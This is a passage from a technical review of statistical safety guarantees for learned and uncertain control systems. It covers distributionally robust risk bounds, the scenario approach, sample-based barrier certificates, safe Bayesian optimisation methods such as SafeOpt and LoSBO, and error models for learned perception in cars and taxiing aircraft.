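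Lowering the nominal failure probability p barely reduces the worst-case failure probability, because p enters only through a logarithm. With p at one in a billion, the worst case is still 0.8 in 1,000. To keep the worst case below ten in a million when p is one in a million, the radius must be under 0.000014 nats.

Most distributions in the set raise the risk much less than the worst one does. Moving the mean of the Gaussian error by 0.14 standard deviations towards the dangerous side reaches the limit of 0.01 nats but only doubles the risk. Widening the Gaussian by 10 percent also reaches the limit and raises the risk to 8 in a million. An analyst who can justify a Gaussian shape would get a much smaller bound from limits on its mean and standard deviation, but the bound would then depend on that assumption.

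KL divergence is not symmetric. If the set limits D(P‖Q) to 0.01 nats instead of D(Q‖P), the worst-case risk is about 1 in 100. Readers therefore can't interpret a published radius without knowing the order of the two distributions.

Shifts in the disturbance distribution also accumulate over a mission. If the distribution at each of 1,000 steps can differ from the nominal one by 0.01 nats, the distribution over the whole mission can differ by 10 nats. For a nominal mission failure risk of one in a million, the upper bound on the risk is then 76 percent.

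### Setting the radius

When the nominal distribution comes from n i.i.d. samples, statistical theory gives a radius that covers the true distribution with confidence 1 − β. For total variation, the analyst first sorts the outcomes into k categories. A sufficient radius is then

r = √( (ln(2^k − 2) + ln(1/β)) / (2n) )

With ten categories, 10,000 samples and β = 0.01, the radius r is 0.024, so the worst-case risk is at least 2.4 percent, however small the nominal risk is. Reducing r to one in a million would take about 6 trillion samples. The method needs categories because the total variation distance between the empirical distribution of a finite sample and any continuous distribution is 1, and a set with radius 1 contains every distribution.

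A Wasserstein set can be centred directly on the sample. For a single error that always lies in a range of width L, a sufficient radius is

r = L · √( ln(2/β) / (2n) )

For errors of at most 1 metre in either direction, 10,000 samples and β = 0.01 give a radius of 3.3 centimetres. A radius of 1 millimetre takes more than 10 million samples. The radius shrinks more slowly when the error has several components. With six components, halving the radius generally takes 64 times as much data.

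If a KL set is centred on the sample distribution P, the condition D(Q‖P) ≤ r excludes every distribution Q that gives probability to outcomes absent from the sample. If none of the sampled runs failed, the worst-case risk is therefore zero at every radius r. Statistical theory supports putting the sample first, as in D(P‖Q) ≤ r. For the two outcomes "failure" and "no failure", the one-sided radius for n samples at confidence 1 − β is ln(1/β)/n, so a radius of 0.01 nats corresponds to about 460 samples at 99 percent confidence.

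These formulas cover only sampling error. If the samples come from summer driving and the car will also drive in winter, the sample size n does not determine the radius. The analyst has to estimate the change in distribution from other data or justify a limit on it, and the KL example shows how much a small misjudgement can affect the risk bound.

### Counting failures

Testers who only want the failure probability of a finished system do not need a distribution over all disturbances. They can run the system n times under i.i.d. conditions and count the failures. If k runs fail, the exact binomial upper limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the value p_U that solves

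Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)^(n − i) = β

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. If the true failure probability were p_U, a result as good as the observed one would occur with probability β. With no failures, only the first term remains:

p_U = 1 − β^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/β)/n

This is also the worst case over a KL-divergence set of radius ln(1/β)/n, with the sample distribution as the first argument of the divergence. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 runs if none fail, and about 6,640 if one fails.

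The exact limit is much tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound on how far the average of bounded, independent quantities can stray from its expected value. After 4,603 failure-free runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 2.2 percent, 22 times the exact one. With n failure-free runs, the Hoeffding limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas the exact limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

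Testers must choose n and the system before testing. Suppose a team submits ten controllers to the 4,603-run test, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. Each has a 1 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10 percent. To keep 99 percent confidence across all ten, the team should use β = 0.001 for each.

### The scenario approach

Engineers often use samples to choose a design as well as to test it. The zero-failure formula does not apply to those samples, because the engineers selected a design that works on them. The scenario approach corrects for the selection:

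1. Draw N i.i.d. samples, or scenarios, of the disturbance.
2. Find the best design that meets the safety constraint in every scenario.
3. Use N and the number of decision variables d to limit the probability ε that a new disturbance violates the constraint.

The constraint must be convex in the decision variables, which means that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. In such a problem, at most d scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. The violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

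Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

This is the Clopper–Pearson condition for d − 1 failures in N runs. Each decision variable after the first raises the required number of runs as much as one observed failure would. The earlier formula, N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d), is a simpler sufficient condition.

For a risk of 1 in 1,000, β of one in a million and ten decision variables, the simpler condition requires 2,000 × (13.8 + 10), or about 48,000 samples. The exact sum requires about 32,700. Ten more decision variables would add 20,000 samples to the simpler figure. A neural network with a million adjustable weights would need about 2 billion samples under the simpler condition, and the constraint would usually not be convex either. The approach therefore suits designs with few free parameters. There may also be no design that is safe in all the scenarios, which would leave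 nothing to certify.

Conformal prediction, a related way to set thresholds from data, needs only exchangeable samples.

### Control actions chosen from samples

Mestres and colleagues apply these ideas to single control actions. They use a function h that is nonnegative in safe states and negative elsewhere. In the current state x, the controller looks for an action for which

P( h(next state) ≥ α · h(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

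where α is a constant between 0 and 1. They call h a probabilistic control barrier function if every safe state has such an action. For the walking robot in the corridor, h is 0.25 − y², where y is the distance from the centre line in metres.

The controller can check the condition with moments or with samples. In the corridor simulation, the scenario method used 113 samples and the Hoeffding method 3,252. The Hoeffding method also requires known limits on the quantities it averages. As noise increased, no action met the condition at a standard deviation of 0.03 for a method that uses only the mean, 0.13 for Hoeffding, 0.16 for Cantelli and 0.21 for the scenario method. The scenario method took about 80 milliseconds per action, compared with less than 4 for the others.

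Long horizons quickly make the mission guarantee too weak to be useful, as with the 88 percent risk limit for the corridor. A 99 percent guarantee over 20 steps, with 99 percent confidence, requires δ = β = 0.0005 for each step. The simple scenario formula then gives a sample size of about 34,000 instead of 113.

The confidence calculation also has a gap. The proof covers one step from a fixed state, and a union bound extends it to all the steps of the mission. But every step uses the same samples, which influence the robot's actions and therefore the states it reaches. An unlucky set of samples could lead the robot to states where the estimate from those samples is poor. A proof that holds for all states at once would close this gap.

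In the hardware test, Mestres and colleagues recorded disturbances over 5,000 steps on a slippery, slanted course. A controller using the Hoeffding method succeeded in four of five runs, while the controllers that ignored the disturbances consistently left the safe area. This is good evidence of an improvement but weak evidence about the failure probability, because the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for one failure in five runs is 66 percent at 95 percent confidence. Successive steps of a walking robot are also unlikely to be independent, so the 5,000 measurements probably contain less information than the Hoeffding formula assumes.

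### Interval models built from noise samples

A planner can also store the uncertainty in a table of transitions. Badings, Romao and colleagues, in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, divide the continuous state space into regions and treat each region as one state of an interval Markov decision process. This state-transition model gives each transition probability as an interval instead of a single number.

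One example is a drone whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms, flying in wind of unknown distribution. There is no basis for treating one mass as more likely than another, so the analysis allows every mass in the range and uses probabilities only for the wind. It takes many wind samples for a given starting region and action. For each sample, it draws a box around all the positions the drone could reach next, given the possible masses and starting points. It then uses the number of boxes that lie entirely inside a target region to calculate a lower limit on the probability of landing there, and the number that touch the region to calculate an upper limit.

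Suppose that 20 of 1,000 boxes touch an unsafe region and 12 of them lie entirely inside it. Clopper–Pearson limits, each at 99 percent confidence, put the transition probability between about 0.5 and 3.3 percent. Part of the interval's width comes from the finite sample, and more wind data would reduce it. The rest comes from the drone's unknown mass and the size of the regions, and the engineer could reduce it only by weighing the drone or dividing the space more finely.

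The planner then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching the goal safely over all values in the intervals. This is cautious because the worst case can combine different unfavourable values in different states, even if no single wind distribution could produce them all.

All the intervals must be correct at the same time. With a million intervals and a total β of 0.01, a union bound gives each interval a β of one in 100 million. With 1,000 samples, the upper limit on the risk in one step is then 1.8 percent, even if no box touches the unsafe region. If that limit applied at each of 20 steps, the worst-case mission risk would be 31 percent.

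The method of Badings and colleagues assumes that the noise is i.i.d., that the dynamics are linear apart from the unknown parameters, and that the engineer knows the range of those parameters. Because this noise is added to the motion, the same samples can be used for every state. If gusts are stronger near buildings, the same samples no longer apply to every state, and the intervals estimated from them can be too narrow.

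### Learning a certificate from observed transitions

When the dynamics are known, a method needs samples only of the noise. *LUCID*, by Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, treats the whole closed loop, including any neural network in it, as a black box. It learns a barrier certificate from pairs of states observed one step apart. The certificate bounds the failure risk by η + cT, where η is its highest value over the initial states.

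The limit on expected growth per step, c, is the difficult part because the verifier has no formula for the next state. It estimates the expected value of a function after one step as a weighted sum over the observed transitions, giving more weight to those that began near the current state. Writing the certificate as a short sum of sine and cosine waves then turns the search into a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

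The bounds can be loose. For the simplest test system, which halves its state at every step and adds Gaussian noise, Casablanca and colleagues certify a safety probability of 93.07 percent over 15 steps, but a direct calculation puts the failure probability below one in a billion. For two nonlinear benchmarks with 1,000 samples each, the guarantees were 63.17 and 51.63 percent over five steps. For a car that overtakes another under neural-network control, the guarantee was 53.66 percent and took about 94 minutes to compute. Simulations of the benchmarks from selected starting points gave 95 to 100 percent, but they do not cover every starting point.

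The theory places an ambiguity set around the estimated transition behaviour, with a radius that the user can adjust. In the benchmarks, however, Casablanca and colleagues certify safety only for the empirical distribution. The published percentages therefore do not account for sampling error, even though they look very cautious. For the simplest system, they separately confirmed the certificate using the known dynamics. For the other systems, a radius large enough to cover sampling error would lower the guarantees, two of which are already close to 50 percent.

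LUCID also assumes smooth dynamics, a fully measured state, and i.i.d. transitions with starting states spread uniformly over the state space. A simulator can supply such data easily, but a real car would have to start in many nearly unsafe states. The bound becomes vacuous when η + cT reaches 1. In the simplest example, with η = 0.006 and c = 0.004, this happens after about 250 steps.

### Learning from repeated trajectories

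Lavaei uses complete trajectories, whose successive states depend on each other. The method averages N repetitions of one experiment, then finds a quadratic certificate and a controller that work for every system consistent with the data and the noise limits.

The confidence level depends on how closely the average squared noise in the N repetitions matches its expected value. For a spacecraft example with zero-mean noise, the formula reduces to

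β = 54/N

With 1,283 repetitions, β is about 0.04, so the guarantee of 93 percent safety over 20 steps holds with 96 percent confidence. With 54 or fewer repetitions, the confidence is zero. Reaching 99.9 percent confidence would take 54,000 repetitions. High confidence requires so many because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which makes β fall only in inverse proportion to the number of repetitions. In the scenario approach, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of 1/β.

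Lavaei needed fewer repetitions in two other examples, obtaining 92 percent safety over 100 steps for the chaotic Lorenz system from 77 repetitions, and 95 percent for the related Chen system from 328. These numbers are small because the tolerance for error in the average was large. In the Lorenz example it was 0.1, whereas the noise variance was at most 0.006. A tolerance equal to that variance would require about 24,000 repetitions for the same confidence. A large tolerance is legitimate, but it makes a suitable controller harder to find.

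Looser limits on the noise weaken both the safety guarantee and the confidence in it. When Lavaei raised the variance limit in the Lorenz example from 0.006 to 0.01 and allowed a small nonzero mean, the safety guarantee fell from 92 to 90 percent and the confidence from 99.5 to 99 percent.

The noise must also be i.i.d., the dynamics must be polynomial, and every state must be measurable. Lavaei derives the confidence formula for Gaussian noise and extends it to other distributions if the engineer knows an upper bound on the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the noise. A Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has an infinite fourth moment, so the formula gives no confidence however many repetitions are run. A method that doesn't require a named distribution can therefore still depend on the distribution's tail.

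### Guarantees without a time limit

The finite-time method of Wu and colleagues combines the scenario approach with a barrier function and guarantees safety for K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. This tends to zero as the horizon grows. In a follow-up, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, obtain a guarantee for all future time by splitting the problem in two:

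1. Find a robust invariant set, a part of the safe set that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance.
2. Use disturbance samples to show that the system probably reaches this set within K steps without first becoming unsafe.

Once the system is inside the invariant set, further steps add no risk. The guarantee is still (1 − ε)^K, but K now counts only the steps needed to reach the set. The simple scenario formula gives the sample size, with the certificate's coefficients and one auxiliary variable as the decision variables.

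One example has a circular safe set with radius 1. In each step, the distance r from the centre changes by the factor

|0.5 + (0.4 + r²) · d|

where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. At d = 1, the factor is at most 1 only if r² ≤ 0.1, so the largest invariant set is a disc with 10 percent of the safe area. A worst-case analysis cannot certify anything outside it. But d has a standard deviation of only 0.07, and even at the edge of the safe set, it takes a disturbance of about five standard deviations to push the system out.

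With ε = 0.03 and 99.9 percent confidence, the sample-based method certified about 87 percent of the area. The guaranteed probability of safety was 97 percent for states one step from the invariant set, 86 percent for states five steps away and 63 percent for states 15 steps away. From one starting point, the method guaranteed a 94 percent probability of staying safe for all time, while the finite-time bound fell to about 5 percent after 100 steps.

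In all nine of their test systems, Wu and colleagues certified a larger region at 80 percent safety than the worst-case methods could, though the size of the gain varied. For a system with six state variables, the certified region covered the whole safe set, but only 19 percent of that set had a guarantee of 80 percent or more, compared with 6.5 percent for the invariant set alone. In 1,000-step simulations of a predator–prey model, the observed safety rates were above the certified limits.

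The probability calculated for reaching the invariant set requires i.i.d. disturbances, so persistent wind could invalidate it. Inside the set, the order and dependence of disturbances do not matter, because the system stays safe under every permitted sequence. Like the finite-time method, both parts of the analysis require exactly known dynamics and a known, bounded set of disturbances. If the safe set contains no robust invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point, provided that the disturbances can come arbitrarily close to every point in their set.

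The limit on the disturbances is the hardest assumption to support with data. If one disturbance in a million exceeds it, a sample of 1,500 would almost certainly contain no such case, but the system would encounter about ten over 10 million steps. Each could push the system out of the invariant set, so a guarantee for all time needs a physical reason for the limit, such as the maximum force of a motor.

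## Error bounds for learned models of the system

Wu and colleagues' guarantees require exactly known dynamics, but engineers often have only a few noisy measurements to fit a model to. A safety bound then needs a limit on the model's error at unmeasured points. The measurements alone can't provide this limit, because the true function could take any value between two data points, so the analyst has to assume something about how sharply it can vary.

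### From measurements to an error band

Suppose engineers are tuning one setting of the braking car, the time to collision x at which it starts to brake fully. Let f(x) be the car's smallest distance from the obstacle, which must be at least 5 metres. At 20 metres per second, with instant braking at 8 metres per second squared, f(x) would be 20x − 25. The real function also depends on tyres and brake lag, so the engineers don't know it. They know that x = 2 seconds is safe and would like to brake later.

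A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that engineers update with data. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the values at two settings are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

where ℓ is the length scale. The kernel is 1 for identical settings, 0.61 for settings one length scale apart and 0.01 for settings three apart. After n measurements y, the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ are

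μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured settings, k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each measured setting, I is the identity matrix and λ is the assumed noise variance. With a single measurement and λ = 0.01, σ is 0.10 at the measured setting, 0.87 where the kernel value is 0.5, and 1 far from it. The same formulas give error bands for a learned dynamics model, with one function for each state variable.

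The error band is μ(x) ± κσ(x). If f really were a random draw from the Gaussian process, κ = 2 would cover it at any one setting with probability 95 percent. But the car has one fixed function, and a safety argument needs the band to contain it at every setting and after every measurement. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) obtain a multiplier with this property from earlier theory:

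κ = B + (s/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/β) )

The confidence level is 1 − β, and the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter s. The determinant, det, grows as measurements accumulate. B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions built from combinations of kernel functions.

### What the norm measures

The RKHS norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is, relative to the kernel. For a sum of bumps with heights aᵢ centred at xᵢ,

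‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If a function equals +1 at one setting and −1 at another, and the kernel value between the settings is ρ, the function's norm is at least √(2/(1 − ρ)). This bound is 1.4 for settings far apart, 4.5 for settings about half a length scale apart (ρ = 0.9), and 14 for settings a seventh of a length scale apart (ρ = 0.99). When ρ = 0.99, the minimum norm for a function that equals +1 at both settings is only about 1.

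The norm usually makes up most of the multiplier. With B = 10, s = 0.1, λ = 0.01, β = 0.01 and one measurement, κ is 13.7, and 3.7 of that comes from the noise. Far from the data, the valid band extends 13.7 either side of the prediction. A band of two standard deviations extends only 2, even though a function with norm 10 can reach values of 10.

Engineers have no good way to choose B. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many ways, for example as an energy that penalises high frequencies, but Fiedler and colleagues know of none that lets engineers calculate a value for B from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. The kernel can also be wrong. The squared exponential kernel produces only infinitely smooth functions, so a function with a kink, such as one caused by brakes reaching their maximum force, has no finite norm.

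### How SafeOpt uses the band

Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting of a system in few trials by fitting a statistical model after each one. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds the requirement that every trial be safe. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune flying robots and deep brain stimulation. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and repeats four steps:

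1. Compute the lower and upper edges of the band, ℓ(x) and u(x), from all measurements so far.
2. Add a new setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h. Here h is the safety threshold and L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply f can rise or fall.
3. Within the safe set, pick out the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set.
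4. Try whichever of these has the widest band.

With the valid multiplier, all trials are safe with probability at least 1 − β, but the bands are often too wide to use in practice. Every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of replaced the multiplier with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee.

### Bands that are too narrow or too wide

Fiedler and colleagues first checked how often the two-standard-deviation band contains the whole function. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2 and, for each one, drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements between 0 and 1. On average, a function left the band in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, so some functions left the band far more often than others.

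They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with a correct Lipschitz constant and, for the valid formula, a failure rate guaranteed to be at most 1 percent. A run counts as a violation if it tries any unsafe setting. Final performance is the run's gain above the safety threshold as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Band | Never started exploring | Violations, average function | Violations, worst function | Final performance |
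|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, norm overstated as 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

On the worst function, the fixed band led to violations in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, and the understated norm led to violations in 1,338. The guarantee of at most 1 percent applies to each function separately, so the understated norm does not meet it, even though its average violation rate was 0.86 percent. An engineer has only one system, which may resemble the worst function. A kernel with a length scale four times too long also caused violations.

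Overstating the norm is conservative in the sense used throughout, since a larger B admits more functions, but it stops exploration. In the single-measurement example, the band at the measured setting extends 1.4 below the prediction when B is 10 and 10.3 below it when B is 100. SafeOpt can certify a neighbouring setting only if the band's lower edge is above the threshold, so with B = 100 the measured value would have to exceed the threshold by more than 10. Repeating the trial about 57 times would bring the lower edge back to 1.4 below the prediction, but these runs had only 20 trials. It is also unclear what "very large" means for a quantity that engineers cannot estimate.

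### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the norm out of the safety argument altogether. Their method, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), declares a setting x′ safe if a measurement y at some setting x satisfies

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h

where E is the largest possible noise. The proof is short. The true value at x is at least y − E, and between x and x′ the function can fall by at most L·|x − x′|. The Gaussian process now only suggests which safe setting to try next, so a poor kernel or a narrow band can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

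For the car, L is 20 metres per second, because braking one second later at that speed brings the car 20 metres closer to the obstacle. If a trial at x = 2 seconds ends 15.2 metres from the obstacle and E is 0.5 metres, LoSBO certifies settings down to 2 − 9.7/20, or about 1.52 seconds. By the simple formula, the closest distance at that setting is 5.3 metres. If the engineers had taken L from tests at 10 metres per second, they would have certified settings down to 1.03 seconds, at which the car hits the obstacle.

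The original SafeOpt already assumed a known Lipschitz constant L. LoSBO keeps this assumption and relies on it more heavily, but replaces the kernel and norm assumptions with a hard limit on the noise. Engineers can examine both L and the noise limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physics or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials on the real system is circular, because those trials must already be safe. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also warns that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial.

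The noise limit E can be just as hard to justify. If the car processes ten frames per second, each missed frame delays braking by 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 2 metres further before stopping, which is four times the assumed E. If the detector can miss any frame, the noise has no finite limit. The guarantee also applies to f, the value without noise. Fiedler and colleagues recommend doubling E to avoid measurements that falsely indicate a violation. If the noise is real variation in where the car stops, doubling E also keeps the actual stopping distances above the threshold.

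LoSBO had no violations in the tests and a final performance of 90.9 percent, better than SafeOpt with the true norm. Only 0.018 percent of runs failed to start. However, L was computed from the test functions themselves and then increased by 10 percent, so the tests don't show how well engineers would choose it. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee of exploring far enough to find the best reachable setting.

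### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during the search. Their first version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), starts with a neural network that predicts the norm from the fitted model and the density of the measurements. It then generates q random functions that pass through the data up to noise, and requires B to be at least

average norm + (largest possible norm − smallest) · √( ln(2/β) / (2q) )

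The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for using only q random functions. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such functions. Generating more functions gives a more precise estimate of that average but no information about the real system. The average also depends on how large the user lets the random bumps be, so an engineer cannot directly check the assumption.

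The successor, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), replaces the average with one of the largest norms. It assumes that the true norm and the random functions' norms are i.i.d. With 64 random functions, the second-largest norm is at least the true norm with 90 percent probability, at 99 percent confidence. This follows from the Clopper–Pearson condition for one failure, so raising the probability to 99.9 percent at the same confidence takes about 6,640 functions. Generating that many takes little computation, so the weak point is the i.i.d. assumption.

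Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption puts a prior on f and makes the method essentially Bayesian. They argue that guessing a tight norm bound also imposes prior knowledge. An engineer can compare the random functions with past systems of the same type, but a single new system provides only one draw.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated two norms, well within the permitted 10 percent. The test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so they suited the method's assumption. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt missed the best setting when given a norm of 25 and made unsafe trials when given 1, while the new method avoided both problems. It also tuned a real balancing pendulum for 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. But with the parameters used, the theory allows an 11 percent chance that some trial is unsafe, 10 percent for the norm plus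 1 percent for the band.

Both versions also estimate separate norms for small regions around the tried settings, because a single norm for the whole range can be huge due to regions the search should never enter. Tokmak and colleagues illustrate this with a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant at each step. After 100,000 steps, a factor of 0.9999 shrinks the distance about 22,000-fold, and a factor of 1.0001 enlarges it by as much. Local norms allow faster exploration in the smooth region, but measurements there may give little warning of such a jump just beyond it. A Lipschitz constant taken from the smooth side would not hold across the jump either.

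### Accepting a share of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop all assumptions about f and give up the aim of having no unsafe trials. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts the band in response to observed failures, using a form of conformal prediction. It keeps a running score Δ:

Δ(next) = Δ + η · (1 if the trial was unsafe, otherwise 0) − η · α′

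The step size is η, and α′ is a target slightly below α, the permitted share of unsafe trials. A higher score widens the band. Once the score reaches 1, the band becomes infinitely wide, and only the settings known to be safe from the start remain available.

Suppose the engineers allow up to 10 percent of 50 trials to be unsafe, with η = 1 and an initial score of 0. The formula for α′ gives 0.061. The first unsafe trial raises the score to 0.94 and the multiplier from 0 to 1.87. If the next trial is also unsafe, the score rises to 1.88, and it then takes 15 trials at the initial safe settings to bring it below 1 again. For any f, at most five of the 50 trials can be unsafe.

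This method replaces the norm assumption with a tolerated failure rate, and engineers can check compliance by counting unsafe trials. It still needs at least one safe setting, and either noise-free observations of safety or a known limit on the tail of the noise. It suits a comfort limit that passengers can tolerate exceeding occasionally, but not collision avoidance, where five collisions in 50 trials would be unacceptable. The bound covers the share of unsafe trials during tuning, not the risk of the setting finally chosen.

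### Recent work

Many newer methods still assume a known norm. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) requires a bound for every component of the unknown dynamics, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption about the error of a prior model. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers different types of noise but still assumes the norm is known.

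In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) defend the assumption of a known norm bound as a reasonable minimal requirement for learning unknown dynamics safely. When the bound is unknown, they suggest using a conservative overestimate and accept slower exploration. Some prior assumption is necessary, but in the SafeOpt tests, setting the bound to twice the true norm kept two thirds of runs from starting.

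*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant. Instead, the engineer supplies a procedure for generating random functions, which may include jumps. The method draws many functions consistent with the data and uses the lowest and highest values at each setting as the band. The scenario approach determines how many draws are needed. For one unknown function on a grid of 1,000 settings, a 1 percent risk at 99 percent confidence takes about 210,000 draws, though a refined condition can give tighter bands. Engineers can plot the sampled functions and judge whether they look plausible, which is easier than judging a norm. The guarantee still requires the real function to behave like another draw from the procedure. The method tuned a real pendulum without a violation, but that result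 does not test the assumption for other systems.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) estimate the norm of f from samples in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. The smoothest function through a set of exact measurements has a computable norm that never exceeds the true one. As the measurements get denser, this norm rises towards the true value at a rate that depends on the smoothness of f. For example, if the squared norm is 60, 80, 90 and 95 as the spacing halves each time, each increase is half the previous one. A curve fitted to these values levels off at 100, which gives an estimated norm of 10.

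This method replaces a numerical norm bound with the assumption that f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. Engineers can partly check this assumption, because the computed norms grow without limit if f lies outside the kernel's space. But a finite sample cannot exclude a narrow spike between the measured points, and the theory does not cover the squared exponential kernel. The method also needs noise-free measurements at freely chosen points, and taking them must be safe. That is possible when a network imitates a computationally demanding control algorithm that a computer can evaluate anywhere, but not when each measurement requires driving a real car towards an obstacle.

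## Modelling the errors of learned perception

A limit on how quickly errors grow can also make learned perception safer. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) studies a network that estimates a car's position from camera images. Suppose the network's error is 0.2 metres at a position in the training data and grows by at most 0.1 metres for every metre the car moves away. The error is then at most 0.5 metres anywhere within 3 metres of that position. Dean and colleagues design a controller that keeps the car inside such regions. They need only a limit on the error, not its distribution, and they reject a Gaussian model of it.

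Fog and low sun change the image that a car's camera records from a given position, so a network may miss an obstacle that it detected from the same spot a day earlier. Analysis of learned controllers mostly assumes that each position always produces the same image, but analysts often account for such changes by describing perception by the probability of each error in each state.

### Why an average detection rate misleads

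The easiest probability to measure is the average over a test set. In 2025, Cleaveland and colleagues tested their verification method on an artificial detector that illustrates the problem with this average. At a distance of x metres, it detects an obstacle with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1 · (x − 35)))

This is 18 percent at 50 metres, 50 percent at 35 metres and 95 percent at 5 metres. For test images spread evenly between 5 and 50 metres, the average is 63 percent.

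Suppose the braking car approaches at 20 metres per second, takes an image every 5 metres starting 50 metres from the obstacle, and brakes fully after its first detection. To stop in time, it has to detect the obstacle from at least 35 metres away, which gives it four chances. If misses are independent, the average miss rate gives a probability of 0.37⁴, or about 2 percent, that it misses all four. The miss rates at the four distances give 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.62 × 0.50, or 19 percent. The average is too low because it includes images taken at shorter distances, where the detector misses less often but the car is already too close to stop.

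The controller also affects the average. A braking car moves slowly near the obstacle and records many easy images there, which raises the average without making the detector any better at 50 metres.

Weather can matter even more than distance. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reports simulations of a car following another along a lane, with three controllers, three road shapes and six kinds of weather. The car safely completed all 54 combinations when it had exact measurements, but with learned perception it completed all nine in clear weather and none of the 45 in fog and rain.

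### Error tables for an aircraft on a taxiway

An early remedy was to measure a separate error rate for each state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from a camera image. The researchers divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 images, and counted how often it mistook one range for another.

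TaxiNet chose the correct distance range for 62 percent of the images. On the centre line it was right 84 percent of the time, which Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute to training data that mostly showed aircraft following the line. At the far left it was right only 25 percent of the time, and 38 percent of the time it placed the aircraft on the centre line. The network was therefore least reliable near the edges of the taxiway, where a mistake is most dangerous.

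They turned these frequencies into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. They then used the program PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far. For example, an aircraft at the far left and pointing left leaves the taxiway in the next step if the network reports that it is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The two errors have probabilities of 0.382 and 0.043. The model treats them as independent, so the computed risk is 1.6 percent. If glare tends to cause both errors at once, the risk could be as high as 4.3 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a table of joint errors would be more precise.

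The frequencies also come from a finite sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final result, but the calculation could not go beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. It also left out any confusion that did not appear in the data. TaxiNet, for instance, never mistook the far left for the right-hand side in 398 images, but even if the images were independent, the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.75 percent at 95 percent confidence.

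### From single rates to intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues replace each estimated rate with an interval that should contain every true rate within a range of states. For the braking car, their method has five steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Count the detections in each bin and compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the detection rate. Divide the permitted error probability β equally among the m bins, as in the drone's interval model.
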